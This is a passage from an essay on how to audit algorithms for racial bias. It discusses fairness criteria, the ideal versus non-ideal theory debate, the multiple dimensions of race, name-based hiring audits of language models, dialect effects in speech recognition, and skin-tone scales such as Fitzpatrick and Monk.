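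Fazelpour and Lipton point out that white students attend American universities at different rates from both East Asian and Black students, and that both differences violate demographic parity. Yet East Asian students do better than white students despite a history of discrimination against them, while discrimination helped to produce the gap between Black and white students. A university that applied the criterion mechanically would change its admissions in the same way in response to both gaps. Watson-Daniels connects this sort of reasoning with what the sociologist Eduardo Bonilla-Silva calls abstract liberalism, in which people appeal to a principle such as equal opportunity and leave out who was historically denied the opportunities.

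This objection is stronger against some uses of the criteria than against others. Even with a symmetric formula, a council that finds a gap in false alerts can ask which group is subject to the extra alerts and what its history with the police has been. A developer who only adjusts a model until the two numbers agree has no reason to ask these questions.

Hanna and colleagues recommend fitting the aspect of race to the technology being audited. The reasoning given here for that recommendation is a reconstruction. An audit needs groups, and no list of groups is neutral, so the auditor needs a reason for choosing one category scheme over another. The best reasons come from how the technology might fail and who would suffer if it did. For a face classifier, cameras that underexpose dark skin are a reason to group people by skin type. For a speech recognition system, dialect makes more sense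 than skin type. For software that screens written job applications, the auditor might look at names, since the software never sees a face.

Even Gender Shades, which Hanna and colleagues treat as a model audit, follows their advice only in part. It replaced race with a visible trait but kept the binary gender labels that the products used. Hanna and colleagues remark in a footnote that Buolamwini and her co-authors did not treat gender in a similar way.

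Choosing the salient trait can also be circular, because an auditor has to guess why the system fails, which is often what the audit is supposed to help find out. Buolamwini and Gebru had good grounds for suspecting skin tone. But if face shape had mattered more, grouping by skin type would have blurred the real pattern, and readers could not have known this from the results. An auditor can reduce this risk by recording several traits and checking which one correlates most strongly with the errors.

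### Ideal and non-ideal theory

The criticism of fairness ideals comes from a dispute in political philosophy. John Rawls worked out principles for a just society by assuming that nearly everyone complies with them, an approach philosophers call ideal theory. In its simplest application, ideal theory treats the just society as a goal and measures the injustice of the present society by its distance from that goal.

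Charles Mills attacked ideal theory in "'Ideal Theory' as Ideology" (2005). Mills accepted that critics of injustice need moral ideals, but objected that ideal theorists describe society as if it were already close to just and say almost nothing about oppression. In a country built on slavery and conquest, such a theory lacks the concepts to describe the main injustices. Mills called it "ideology" because Mills thought this silence suited the people who had gained from those injustices.

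Onora O'Neill distinguished abstraction, which leaves things out, from idealization, which adds things that are false. A fairness criterion that compares two groups' false positive rates is only an abstraction, as any measurement must be. It becomes an idealization when someone assumes that the groups are in the same position in every other respect, so that equal rates are enough for equal treatment.

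Computer scientists who work on fairness rarely describe themselves as ideal theorists, but they may still be, since ideal theory is usually an unstated habit rather than a declared method, as *Ideal theory in social ontology as ideology* observes about philosophers. Fazelpour and Lipton base their diagnosis on what the researchers do. The researchers state an ideal, such as that race should make no difference to a decision, turn it into a formula, and then alter the algorithm to bring the formula's value closer to zero. This limits the remedies to changes in the algorithm, whatever caused the gap.

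Elizabeth Anderson's *The Imperative of Integration* (2010), a book about racial segregation in the United States, offers a different method. Anderson starts from a problem that people have reason to complain about, looks for its causes, and asks who has the power and the duty to change them. The book treats ideals as hypotheses about what would solve the problem, which people should revise if they fail in practice. For example, Anderson sees little reason to expect that ignoring race today would lead to a just society that takes no notice of race, given what keeps the races apart. Someone who starts from that ideal may instead conclude that universities should ignore race now.

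Anderson's (2014) *Reply to Critics of The Imperative of Integration*, which discusses how "a pragmatist methodology" should treat ideals, is probably the nearest source for the word "pragmatist" in the paper on audits. Hanna and colleagues cite other work by Anderson before and after the key paragraph, but not in it. Anderson's approach treats injustice as a failure in a system. Laurence's (2023) survey, *Justice in Theory and Practice*, shows that it still competes with several others, some of which give ideals of a just society a larger role in guiding action.

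Anderson's method explains how to use ideals but not how to choose categories. Philip Kitcher's "Does 'Race' Have a Future?" (2007) is more useful for that. Kitcher, writing in the tradition of the pragmatists William James and John Dewey, argues that nature does not determine a single correct way to divide people up. In his view, whether to divide them into races depends on what purposes the division serves and whether those purposes outweigh the harm of using it.

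If Kitcher is right, two auditors can sort the same people differently without either making a mistake. An engineer who wants to repair a classifier may need skin tone, while a civil rights lawyer may need the racial categories in the law. On Kitcher's view, both still have to justify their categories, because a scheme that serves no purpose in the audit still has drawbacks. One drawback Hanna and colleagues describe is that careless use of racial categories makes them look like facts of nature.

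Sebastian Benthall and Bruce Haynes suggested using machine learning to replace official races with race-like categories inferred from patterns of segregation. Hanna and colleagues liked the attempt to fit the measure to a particular inequality. But they objected that categories made for studying where people live might mean little in a court or a hiring office, and that people would read them as races anyway.

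### What the criteria miss

If the philosophers' criticism is sound, a system should be able to satisfy the criteria and still wrong people. Fazelpour and Lipton describe a judge who denies parole to everyone without looking at the details of any case. Demographic parity holds because all defendants receive the same decision, and equalized odds holds because the judge refuses everyone who would reoffend and everyone who would not. Yet each defendant has a complaint regardless of how the others fared, because each was entitled to a proper hearing. Calibration would fail if the groups had different base rates, but that failure would be unrelated to the judge's denial of proper hearings.

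The criteria also cover only the groups that somebody thought to compare. If a manager gives lower ratings to heavier or shorter employees, a comparison by race and sex may not reveal the bias.

Enforcing a fairness criterion can hurt some of the people it is meant to help. Lipton and two colleagues studied a type of algorithm that has to select men and women at equal rates without using gender as an input. They tried it on admissions data from a graduate programme in computer science, where it relied on features correlated with gender, such as an applicant's subfield. It favoured applicants in subfields that more women had chosen, such as human-computer interaction, and penalized those in subfields with more men, such as machine learning. The overall rates were equal, but the algorithm also penalized women who applied to work on machine learning, where there were the fewest women.

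These cases suggest that equal error rates are not enough to make a system fair. They don't show that unequal error rates are harmless or that auditors should avoid calculating them. Fazelpour and Lipton themselves call many of the metrics useful diagnostics.

### Can an audit only describe?

The word "disparity" makes it harder to claim that disaggregated analysis is descriptive. A table with 34.5% next to 0.8% shows a difference. Calling that difference a disparity suggests that the two rates should have been closer, which relies on the fairness ideal the auditor had set aside. An auditor who did not care about equality would also have little reason to split the results by group.

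A pragmatist can answer that the complaint doesn't have to rest on equality. A classifier that gets a third of darker-skinned women wrong is a poor product, and would be just as poor if it got a third of everyone wrong. The other groups' results matter because they show that the vendor could build something better, and that the errors fall on people who may already face other disadvantages. This answer is convincing for Gender Shades, but weaker for a system whose error rates are low for everyone and still unequal, such as 0.2% against 0.1%. An objection to that gap has to rest on some view about equality, or on evidence that even rare errors do serious harm.

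The choice of statistic raises a similar difficulty. In the invented court example, an auditor who reports only precision finds no difference between the groups. One who reports false positives finds that the tool wrongly flags a larger share of the people in group A who do not reoffend. One who reports misses finds that it wrongly clears a larger share of the people in group B who do reoffend, which a victim of crime in group B might regard as neglect. All three findings are accurate, but an auditor who chooses one is deciding whose complaint to consider, even if the report names no fairness ideal.

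More elaborate statistics don't remove the choice. Fazelpour and Lipton point out that a single ideal can lead to several metrics with different verdicts. Suppose the court tool uses only prior arrests. By a purely statistical test, race makes a difference, because the tool labels 50% of group A and 25% of group B high-risk. A causal test may let race influence the result through pathways that the tester considers legitimate. The tool passes this test if prior arrests count as legitimate, which is what people disagreed about in the first place.

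Auditors can deal with part of this by publishing the counts, from which readers can calculate whichever rate they care about. But readers can't recalculate the results by skin tone if the auditor recorded only self-identified race. So the auditor still decides which aspects of race are salient, and that depends on whose perspective the auditor takes. Hanna and colleagues, drawing on Anderson and public health research, say auditors should start from the injustices that the affected groups themselves report. Watson-Daniels agrees that researchers undervalue such experience, but warns them not to assume that every colleague from a racial minority is an expert on racism.

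Listening to affected people will not always settle which rate to report, since members of the same community may want different things from a police camera. A man whom officers have stopped twice because of false alerts will care about the FPIR, while his neighbour, whose attacker is on the watchlist, may care more about the TPIR. The auditor still has to choose one rate or report both.

Hanna and colleagues would probably accept much of this. They ask who does the categorizing and for what purpose, which suggests they don't think categories are neutral. The most sensible reading of "descriptive" is that an audit can report a difference without requiring its removal, not that the audit is free of values.

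### The case for an explicit rule

Even a good description of error rates is not enough to decide when to act. In the earlier watchlist example, the camera's FPIR was 1.2% for Black passers-by and 0.075% for everyone else. The council, the police and the vendor could all accept those figures and still disagree about whether to switch the camera off. Fazelpour and Lipton concede that a measured gap on its own gives a decision-maker little moral or legal guidance.

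A rule fixed before the test gives buyers and vendors guidance. A council could write into its contract that no group's FPIR may exceed 0.1%. The vendor would then know what to build, and neither side could wait for the results before deciding what gap was acceptable. The council could hold next year's product to the same limit. Under a purely descriptive approach, the party with more power can read the results and change nothing. Microsoft, IBM and Face++ did improve after Gender Shades without such a rule, but they faced unusual publicity, and a supplier of obscure software to a county court might not feel the same pressure.

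Explicit rules also make trade-offs visible. Once the council knows that it cannot have both equal error rates and equally reliable alerts, it has to say which it prefers and defend the choice. If nobody names a criterion, whoever sets the match threshold still makes the trade-off.

If the council required an equal FPIR for both groups instead of a ceiling, the vendor could comply by making the camera worse for the 8,000 passers-by who are not Black. At a rate of 1.2%, their false alerts would rise from 6 to 96 and the total from 30 to 120, with no benefit to Black passers-by. A ceiling of 0.1% would rule that out and force the vendor to cut false alerts among the 2,000 Black passers-by from 24 to 2. The ceiling is an explicit standard that applies to each group separately, so it avoids the main fault that Fazelpour and Lipton find in comparative criteria. However, it would still allow the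 two groups' rates to differ below 0.1%.

Pragmatists reasonably worry about how such rules will be used once companies can advertise that they meet them. Fazelpour and Lipton cite Pymetrics, a firm that sold hiring software and described it as "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias" based only on demographic parity. An employer could not learn from that claim whether the software picked good candidates from any group, or whether it rejected qualified people from one group more often. Researchers had helped make such claims possible by publishing their metrics as "definitions of fairness".

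The council could treat the 0.1% ceiling as a hypothesis, as Anderson treats ideals, and still keep the benefits of a rule. It would adopt the ceiling for a year, say what it expects the ceiling to achieve, and check whether it did. If wrongful stops have not fallen, perhaps because officers act on doubtful alerts, the council should change the officers' instructions as well as the number. The standard would stay fixed during each test and could be revised between tests. Someone must have the authority and patience to carry out the review, and a vendor will have an interest in making sure that revisions only loosen the rule. Equal performance is not a safe default either, because Pfohl and colleagues proved that even the best predictor seldom achieves it when groups differ.

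### Judging a system without comparing groups

Hanna and colleagues also doubt that an audit always needs racial groups. They cite a survey by Rashida Richardson and colleagues of predictive policing software, which uses past records to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved. In nine of the 13 American jurisdictions surveyed, the software used data that the police had produced while under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices. A city can reasonably refuse to use software built on such records without first calculating error rates by race.

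An error rate could mislead if the records it is measured against are wrong. If officers made false arrests in a Black neighbourhood and those arrests were recorded as crimes, a forecast that sends the police back there will score as accurate. Equal error rates measured against those records would then make the system look fair.

This example still involves some comparison between groups, because investigators who accuse a police force of racial bias often rely on figures for stops, searches or arrests by race. Those figures may already have given the city enough reason to act, so it can do without a racial breakdown of the software's errors.

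Some people object to a system's purpose and would still object if it worked equally well for everyone. Hanna and colleagues quote the technologist J. Khadijah Abdurahman, who wants researchers to go beyond disputing how an algorithm defines protected classes and to reject the caging of human beings altogether. To someone with that view, an audit showing that COMPAS was equally accurate for all races would not answer the objection. Such an audit could do harm if officials used it to defend the system.

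The problem with commercial face classifiers was harder to see from outside, because labelling a portrait as male or female does not in itself single out darker-skinned women. Somebody had to choose the groups and count the errors in each to find that the products performed worst on these women.

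## Deciding which aspect of race to measure

An auditor who wants groups that fit the technology still has to decide what to record about each person. In *The multiple dimensions of race* (2016), the sociologist Wendy Roth argues that researchers use the word "race" for several different variables. These variables are correlated, but the same person can fall into different categories depending on which one is used, and that choice can change how much inequality a study finds.

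Self-identified race includes racial identity, which is how people describe themselves in their own words, and self-classification, which is the option they choose from the limited set on a form. Observed race is the race someone else assigns to them, either on sight or after a conversation, in which a name or an accent may change the impression. Reflected race is the race people believe others assign to them. Phenotype, or physical appearance, is another aspect that can be measured.

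Ana Duarte is a fictional woman who grew up in Massachusetts. Her parents came from Cape Verde, a former Portuguese colony off West Africa, and she has olive skin and dark, curly hair. The table illustrates, with her example, the version of Roth's list that Hanna and colleagues adapted for AI research.

| Dimension | How to record it | What it suits | Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racial identity | Open question | Voting, social networks, attitudes | Cape Verdean |
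| Self-classification | Form with fixed options | Population counts, disease rates | Black |
| Observed race, on sight | A stranger's first impression | Racial profiling, discrimination in public places | White |
| Observed race, after contact | An interviewer's judgment after talking | Discrimination in jobs and housing | Hispanic, because of her surname |
| Reflected race | "What race do most people think you are?" | Perceived discrimination | Mixed |
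| Phenotype | Ratings or measurements of visible traits | Much the same as observed race | Olive skin, curly hair |

Roth also lists racial ancestry. Hanna and colleagues leave it out because geneticists and sociologists have criticized the use of "race" to describe genetic ancestry.

People like Ana affect an audit's results because every error has to be counted under some category. In the earlier watchlist example, 2,000 of the 10,000 unlisted passers-by were Black, and they accounted for 24 of the 30 false alerts. Suppose those figures came from self-classification and officers would see 250 of the 2,000 as white. Suppose too that these 250 people set off three false alerts, the same rate as the other Black passers-by. An audit by observed race would then count 21 false alerts among 1,750 Black people and nine among the other 8,250 people. The FPIR for Black people would stay at 1.2%,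 but the rate for everyone else would rise from 0.075% to 0.109%. The ratio between the two rates would fall from 16 to 11, even though the camera produced the same alerts.

### What happens when surveys use several measures

Roth pairs dimensions of race with outcomes by reasoning about how each kind of inequality arises. Some surveys record race in several ways for the same people, so researchers can check whether the choice of measure matters in practice.

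Howell and Emerson (2017), in *So What "Should" We Use?*, used a 2006 national American survey to compare how well five measures of race predicted household income, education and self-rated health. Contexts' *Measuring Race to Measure Inequality* describes the five: the census list of seven groups, which does not treat Hispanic as a race; the same list with Hispanic added; a "pentagon" of White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and Native American; a split into "Whites", "Honorary Whites" and "Collective Black"; and a rating of skin colour. The pentagon was the best predictor overall and skin colour was the worst.

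Contexts goes too far in concluding that these inequalities follow membership of a racial group and not appearance. A skin colour scale puts light-skinned Asian, Hispanic and white people together, so it could predict income poorly even if darker-skinned people earned less within each group. *The Unceasing Significance of Colorism* (Monk, 2021) argues that comparisons between racial groups hide long-standing inequality by skin colour within those groups. The income result also doesn't give an auditor a reason to use the pentagon when testing a camera, because the groups that differ most in income may not be the ones whose faces the software confuses.

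A more recent comparison found no single best way to code race. In *A Roadmap for Inequality Research*, Williams-Baron and Saperstein (2026) used the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which has followed 12,686 Americans since 1979. The survey contains four records of race: a code from a 1978 screening interview, self-identification in 1979 and again in 2002, and the interviewer's judgment in 17 rounds. The researchers coded these records in 29 ways and tested how well each coding predicted wages, salary, unemployment, depression and school discipline. The best coding varied with the outcome, the person's sex and the statistic used to measure fit.

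The 1978 code never performed best, although the survey's guide recommends it and every data download includes it. Its makers combined observation, the father's race, the language spoken at home and a list of Spanish surnames, and told interviewers to count Filipinos as Hispanic. An auditor who finds a "race" column in a company's database may be looking at a similar mixture.

The choice of measure changed some conclusions about inequality. Men who identified as Black in 2002 had a predicted unemployment rate about 26% higher than men classified as Black by the 1978 code or the 1979 question. Under the 2002 question, white and Hispanic men had almost the same rate (3.61% and 3.64%), while the older measures suggested a larger difference. But the unemployment figures cover 2002 to 2006, so the 2002 question may have predicted them better partly because people had answered it more recently.

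Using two measures of race together usually worked better than using one. Among women who identified as Black, a predicted 29.2% had ever been suspended or expelled from school. When Williams-Baron and Saperstein added interviewers' judgments of the women's race to the model, that estimate fell to 21.9%, and the model gave a separate estimate of 25.4% for women whom interviewers always saw as Black. The researchers take this as a sign that school staff responded to the race they perceived a pupil to be. The evidence is indirect because the interviewers were not the teachers, and they made most of their judgments after the punishments, which had all happened by 1980.

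### When a person's recorded race changes

The order of events matters because a person's circumstances may affect how others classify them. Saperstein and Penner (2012), in *Racial Fluidity and Inequality in the United States*, studied the same survey. At the end of each interview, the interviewer recorded the person as Black, white or other. Between 1979 and 1998, this record changed at least once for 20% of the sample. From one survey to the next, recorded race changed for about 6% of people and recorded sex for 0.27%, so typing errors are unlikely to explain most of the changes in race.

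Saperstein and Penner found that people who had been poor, in prison or unemployed for more than 16 weeks in a year were more likely to be seen as Black at the next interview and less likely to be seen as white. This held after they controlled for the previous interviewer's classification. The interviewers had just heard about each person's work, income and family, and Saperstein and Penner argue that stereotypes about these influenced which race the interviewers recorded.

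Two teams of critics replied that random recording errors could produce the same pattern. If last year's record of someone's race is sometimes wrong, it is an imperfect guide to how interviewers generally see that person. Unemployment is more common among Black Americans, so knowing whether someone is unemployed helps predict this year's record better than last year's record alone, even if losing a job changes nobody's classification.

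In their reply, *Still Searching for a True Race?*, Saperstein and Penner (2016) removed isolated changes in recorded race, where one record differed from the two before it and the two after. Unemployment was associated with 40% higher odds of being seen as Black before the removal and about 50% higher odds after it.

Their simulations of random error weaken their case. With error alone, unemployment had an average effect of 0.33 on being seen as Black, on the model's log-odds scale, compared with 0.32 in the real data. Error also produced most of the effect on being seen as white, although only 2% of the simulations matched its full size. The evidence is stronger for self-identification, where unemployment had an effect of 0.76 on identifying as Black, about twice the average effect that random error produced. The survey shows that observers often disagree about a person's race, but it is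 less certain how much losing status causes changes in racial classification.

Death certificates offer some additional support. *Cause of Death Affects Racial Classification on Death Certificates* compared the race recorded on certificates with the race relatives later reported in a survey. Officials were more likely to record homicide victims as Black, and people who died of cirrhosis as American Indian, even when relatives did not describe them that way.

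Self-classification also varies with social position. In *What Race Am I?*, Latino adults in the United States with low socioeconomic status had 67% higher odds of choosing "another race" over white than those with high status. An auditor who asks people their race learns how they chose to answer that question at that time, but cannot assume the answer is a fixed fact about them.

### Cameras and image generators

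Hanna and colleagues note that in computer vision, phenotype and race as observed on sight are effectively the same, because the software can only use what is visible. Phenotype is therefore the natural starting point for an audit of face software. But it doesn't cover hairstyles, headscarves and make-up, which also affect an image and which people choose partly because of the communities they belong to.

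The best measure of race can also change within a single deployment. Visible traits matter while a police camera compares faces with a watchlist, but once it gives an alert, the race the officer perceives matters too. A test that recorded only skin tone could help the vendor fix the software but might not show the council whether the camera adds to the burden on Black residents.

Hanna and colleagues favour phenotypic groups for many vision audits but warn against treating them as races. They point to physiognomy and phrenology, which claimed to read character from the face and skull and supported scientific racism. An auditor who measures nose width to find out why matches fail should therefore not draw conclusions from those measurements about what kind of people the subjects are.

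A test of an image generator can measure a different aspect of race from the one used in the prompt. *Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026) presents a system that steers a generator towards a chosen mix of people. For a request such as "a doctor", the system can look up the racial make-up of the profession and prompt for Black, white and Asian doctors in those proportions. Nizam and Davis then score the skin tones in the pictures, because they do not think anyone can reliably read race from an image.

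The mismatch limits what their test can show. A generator could meet a target for Asian doctors with only light-skinned people or only dark-skinned people, since "Asian" covers both. Nizam and Davis acknowledge that matching a racial target does not guarantee any particular range of skin tones. They calculate how closely the pictures match a target only when the target is a distribution of skin tones.

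### Names in hiring audits

Hanna and colleagues describe a theory by Maya Sen and Omar Wasow that treats race as a "bundle of sticks", a set of separate elements, some of which a researcher can change. For example, an auditor of hiring software can change only the name on a résumé. The result measures the software's response to the name, which is only one element of race.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five language models this way, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They added 40 different names to each of 12 résumés, using five names for each combination of sex and group (white, Black, Hispanic or Asian). They chose the names from a database whose makers had checked which race and sex people associate with each name. They did the same for loan applications and emergency medical cases, and made 40,726 requests in all.

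None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after correction for multiple testing. When the models rated résumés from 1 to 5, applicants with Black-associated names scored 0.047 points higher than those with white-associated names, with a plausible range of 0.002 to 0.092. When the models made yes-or-no decisions, they shortlisted 56% of applicants, with a gap of 0.2 percentage points in favour of white-associated names. For comparison, distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points in an experiment that sent more than 83,000 applications to real employers.

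When the models ranked candidates, the order in which the candidates were listed mattered at least as much as their names. The models placed the first-listed candidate about a tenth of a position higher than they otherwise would have. An auditor who always listed the white-associated name first could mistake this effect for racial bias.

Would other names have changed the finding? Vohra and Ravikiran repeated their analysis with each name left out in turn, which guards against one unusual name driving the result. It cannot show what would happen with a different list. Suppose that individual names typically move a rating up or down by 0.1 points for reasons unrelated to race, perhaps because one resembles the name of a famous executive. With ten names per race, as here, chance differences between two lists would typically be

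0.1 × √(1/10 + 1/10) = 0.045 points,

about the size of the gap they found. Their statistical model allows for such variation between names, which is one reason to take the wide range around the 0.047 seriously. With 80 names per race, the figure would fall to 0.016. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), another résumé audit, has a list of that size, drawn from voter registration and mortgage records.

A longer list of names doesn't help if they are all biased in the same way. *AgentFairBench* (2026), the benchmark that supplied Vohra and Ravikiran's résumés, has a shorter list. Its Black and white first names come from earlier experiments with employers, and its Hispanic names are among the most common in official records. Distinctive names and common names may suggest different levels of education or income, and Vohra and Ravikiran say they cannot separate these associations from race. An audit of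 distinctively Black names also provides little information about the many Black applicants whose names don't indicate their race.

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) used far more names, with 670 to 1,452 full names for each of six groups. They made 12 versions of 2,484 résumés and asked five models, mostly older ones such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, to estimate a salary for each. Every model gave the male versions a higher average estimate, by 1% to 3%, but differences between racial groups were less consistent across models.

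Besides a name, each version in that study signaled race through a final clause about the applicant's affiliations and sometimes a language, so a racial difference in the results could come from the content of the clause. Keita and colleagues asked four of the models to identify the intended groups. The models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time but the white versions only 8% of the time, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. The study therefore compared applicants whose race was obvious with applicants whose race the models often did not identify. Vohra and Ravikiran did not check what their models inferred from the names, so a small gap in their study could mean that the models inferred race but it had little effect on their output, or that they did not infer it.

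Other audits have reached conflicting results. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes one in which models favoured white applicants over Hispanic ones and another in which they favoured white female-sounding names. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) used 80 Indian names and found no overall difference, but did find gaps for some combinations of model and job. These audits also differed in their models and prompts, so nobody can attribute the disagreement to the names alone. To isolate the effect of the names, an auditor would have to run two independent name lists on the same models and résumés, and ask the models what they infer from each name.

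### Dialect and speech

In the 2020 test of five speech recognizers, Allison Koenecke and colleagues counted about 35 errors per 100 words for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers. The recognizers made more errors for people whose speech had more features of African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak and many other Black Americans do not.

When a test groups speakers only by race, its result depends heavily on who takes part. Suppose a speech recognizer makes 40 errors per 100 words for people who speak a certain dialect and 20 for everyone else, whatever their race. If three-quarters of the Black speakers in a test use the dialect, their average is 35. If only a quarter do, it is 25. If none of the white speakers use it, the gap between Black and white speakers is 15 errors in the first test and five in the second. An auditor who also noted each speaker's dialect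 would find the 20-error difference between dialect speakers and others in both tests.

Error rates by dialect show where the software fails, but the report should also include race to show which community is affected. An employer who uses the recognizer for job interviews needs to know how many Black applicants it will disadvantage, and that depends on how many of them speak the dialect.

Newer experiments have found that dialect also affects language models in written text. Keita and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which models suggested less prestigious jobs to people who wrote in African American English. A hiring audit that changes only the name would miss this effect because all its applicants write in the same way. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore caution that their results may not apply when dialect or a photograph signals an applicant's race.

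### Court and hospital records

Auditors of court software rarely choose how to measure race, because they depend on the race that officials recorded. ProPublica got its COMPAS data from the Broward County Sheriff's Office through a public records request. The records classified defendants as Black, white, Hispanic, Asian, Native American or other. These categories resemble the census list, except that they count Hispanic as a race. ProPublica's reporter did not know how the county had assigned people to them.

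Police records of race can come from what the person said, another state record or an officer's judgment, and practice varies from place to place. The sociologist Pamela Oliver told Hanna and colleagues that a person's recorded race can change between records even within a single jurisdiction. According to *Self-identified Race and Ethnicity and How this is Perceived*, staff and prisoners in American prisons negotiate a classification on arrival, but the official's choice prevails if they disagree.

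An officer's judgment of a defendant's race could be the right measure for some purposes. COMPAS scores depend partly on criminal history, so if police arrest people more readily because they look Black, the race that officers perceive is the relevant one. But if the county copied what defendants wrote on a form, the race column would measure self-classification. ProPublica's readers cannot tell which measure the published error rates are based on.

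Using race as recorded by officers can also distort measured error rates if a person's history influences what the officer writes down. In an invented example, 2,000 defendants do not reoffend, and half identify as Black and half as white. A tool wrongly labels 300 of the Black defendants and 200 of the white defendants high-risk, so the false positive rates are 30% and 20%. Suppose 40 of those 200 white defendants have long arrest records, which raised their scores and also led officers to record them as Black. By recorded race, the tool wrongly labels 340 of 1,040 Black defendants and 160 of 960 white defendants high-risk. The rates become 32.7% and 16.7%, and the gap grows from 10 percentage points to 16, although only 2% of the defendants changed groups. This is a severe case because everyone who changed groups was a false positive, but it shows why a few doubtful classifications can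 matter when the same history affects both the recorded race and the score.

IAPHS's *Beyond the Boxes, Part 3*, guidance from an association of population health researchers, warns that people who study electronic health records may also be analyzing observed race without knowing it. If a hospital receptionist filled in the race field by looking at patients, an audit of a diagnostic tool would report error rates by the race the receptionist perceived. Perceived race could still be useful for studying how staff treat patients, but it is a weaker basis for claims about who has a disease.

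### Measuring race and skin tone on the same people

Recording two aspects of race for the same people is the most direct way to find out whether the choice between them matters. Colombe, Krumer and colleagues (2025), in *Racial bias, colorism, and overcorrection*, did this for decisions by human referees in the Women's National Basketball Association. They used photographs to class players and referees as Black or not, with both human raters and an algorithm, and to measure skin tone on a continuous scale.

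The two approaches led to the same conclusion. From 2004 to 2006 the referees showed no sign of bias. In 2007 the press widely covered a study that found racial bias among referees in the men's league. From then until 2010, women players were called for fewer fouls when more of the referees were of the other race, and also when the referees' skin tone was further from their own. Colombe and colleagues interpret this as overcorrection. The pattern had disappeared by the 2011 to 2014 seasons.

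The agreement between the two measures offers limited reassurance. Both came from the same photographs, so they describe two aspects of appearance, and neither records how the players identify. The study also compared Black people with everyone else, two groups whose average skin tone differs a great deal. Measuring skin tone is more likely to add information when the differences lie within a racial group.

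*Skin Tone and the Health Returns to Higher Status* followed Black and white Americans from adolescence into adulthood. After their social and economic position improved, white and lighter-skinned Black people reported better health, on average, but darker-skinned Black people reported worse health. An average for all Black people would combine these opposite changes and could show almost no effect. Similarly, an audit that recorded only race could miss a software update that changed error rates in opposite directions for lighter-skinned and darker-skinned Black people.

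Recording both race and skin tone is safer when auditors have the resources, and Hanna and colleagues recommend collecting several measures of race where possible. However, this requires collecting more personal information, and dividing participants by both measures leaves smaller groups. To avoid small groups, an auditor with 200 Black participants might report one error rate for all of them, then use skin tone as a continuous measure to check whether errors become more common as skin gets darker.

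### Replacing race with learned categories

*Understanding Race with AI*, in Public Books, sets out Benthall and Haynes's case for replacing official racial categories. They argue that racial categories grew out of a system that ranked people, so software that uses them helps preserve that ranking. But they also argue that software that ignores race will reproduce existing inequality through factors associated with race, such as wealth and social connections.

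They propose collecting detailed information about people's appearance, ancestry, language and social class without recording race. Some of it might come from driving licence photographs and genealogical databases. An unsupervised learning algorithm, which finds patterns without being given categories, would then identify which of these traits are associated with segregation. If people with dark skin and ancestors from a particular continent lived apart from everyone else, the algorithm could group them. Institutions would use these "quasi-racial" groups to detect and correct inequality, and could update them as the population changed.

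Such groups could be useful to an auditor because they might reveal people whom the usual categories hide. For example, darker-skinned Black residents who live apart from lighter-skinned ones could appear as a separate group even if nobody had thought to look for them. Benthall and Haynes also hope that policies built on these groups would be less divisive than ones that name races.

Hanna and colleagues agree with much of the diagnosis but reject the proposed replacement. They argue that people and institutions will keep acting on race whatever researchers measure. If Ana's landlord turns her away for being Hispanic, regardless of the group an algorithm would put her in, a study that no longer records who seems Hispanic will have trouble detecting the discrimination.

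Groups learned from where people live may not suit a court or a hiring office. Benthall and Haynes could answer that an auditor can learn new groups for each setting. That would meet part of the objection, but results from different settings would then be hard to compare, because the same person could be in a disadvantaged group in the housing audit and an advantaged one in the hiring audit.

Hanna and colleagues support their objection that people would treat the new groups as races anyway with the example of genetic ancestry. Researchers have warned for years that ancestry is not the same as race, but customers of ancestry testing companies still read their results as if it were. People would almost certainly also treat a group that an algorithm defined by skin colour and African ancestry as a race, and the group might look more scientific than the old category because a computer had produced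 it.

The proposal also poses a problem for audits of face software, because Benthall and Haynes suggest using facial analysis to read people's traits from photographs. If that analysis works less well on darker skin, it will put darker-skinned people in the wrong groups more often, and the audit will then use those groups to look for errors in similar software. An auditor could reduce the problem by asking people to check how the software described them, and by reporting results for self-identified race alongside the learned groups.

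## Measuring skin tone and other visible traits

Skin tone is visible in photographs, and instruments can measure it. But the scale, the camera and the person assigning the labels can each change which group a face is placed in, and therefore the error rates an audit reports.

### The Fitzpatrick and Monk scales

The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick introduced his scale in 1975 to predict how patients' skin would respond to ultraviolet light. It began with four types meant for white patients, and he later added types V and VI for brown and black skin. The scale now runs from type I, for people who burn and never tan, to type VI, for people who never burn. Doctors assign a type from a patient's skin, hair, eyes and history of sunburn, so the type reflects more than skin colour.

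The Fitzpatrick scale has more categories for light skin than for dark. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues) cites research in which the standard definitions fitted only 42% of an ethnically diverse group. *Beyond Skin Tone* (Thong, Joniak and Xiang, 2023) reports that up to half of dermatologists use the scale to describe race or ethnicity, which is not its purpose.

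Google released the Monk Skin Tone scale in 2022. The sociologist Ellis Monk designed it to cover the range of skin tones found across the Americas. It has ten colours, and an annotator picks the one closest to the person's skin. Nobody outside the project knows how Monk and Google chose the colours.

In *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias*, Cook, Howard and colleagues (2024) asked 1,747 people to rate their own skin on both scales and on a third that the researchers had designed. They compared the ratings with readings from a colorimeter, a hand-held device that lights a small patch of skin and measures its colour. One reading is lightness (L*), which runs from 0 for black to 100 for white. The volunteers' skin ranged from about 30 to 70.

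| Scale | Steps | Difference in L* per step | Variation in ratings explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick | 6 | 14.7 | 30% |
| Monk | 10 | 7.4 | 57% |
| Cook and colleagues' own | 10 | 4.9 | 61% |

The last column shows how much of the variation in ratings between people a statistical model could explain using their measured skin colour, their race and, for the two colour charts, the test conditions. On the Fitzpatrick scale, the full 40-unit range of lightness corresponds to fewer than three steps. Most of the variation in Fitzpatrick ratings therefore comes from something other than skin colour.

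The new scale's lead over Monk's is less impressive because the researchers chose its colours using 2,517 earlier readings from their own laboratory. They also found that Monk's five lightest colours poorly matched the measured skin of the people who picked them.

### Skin colour as a number

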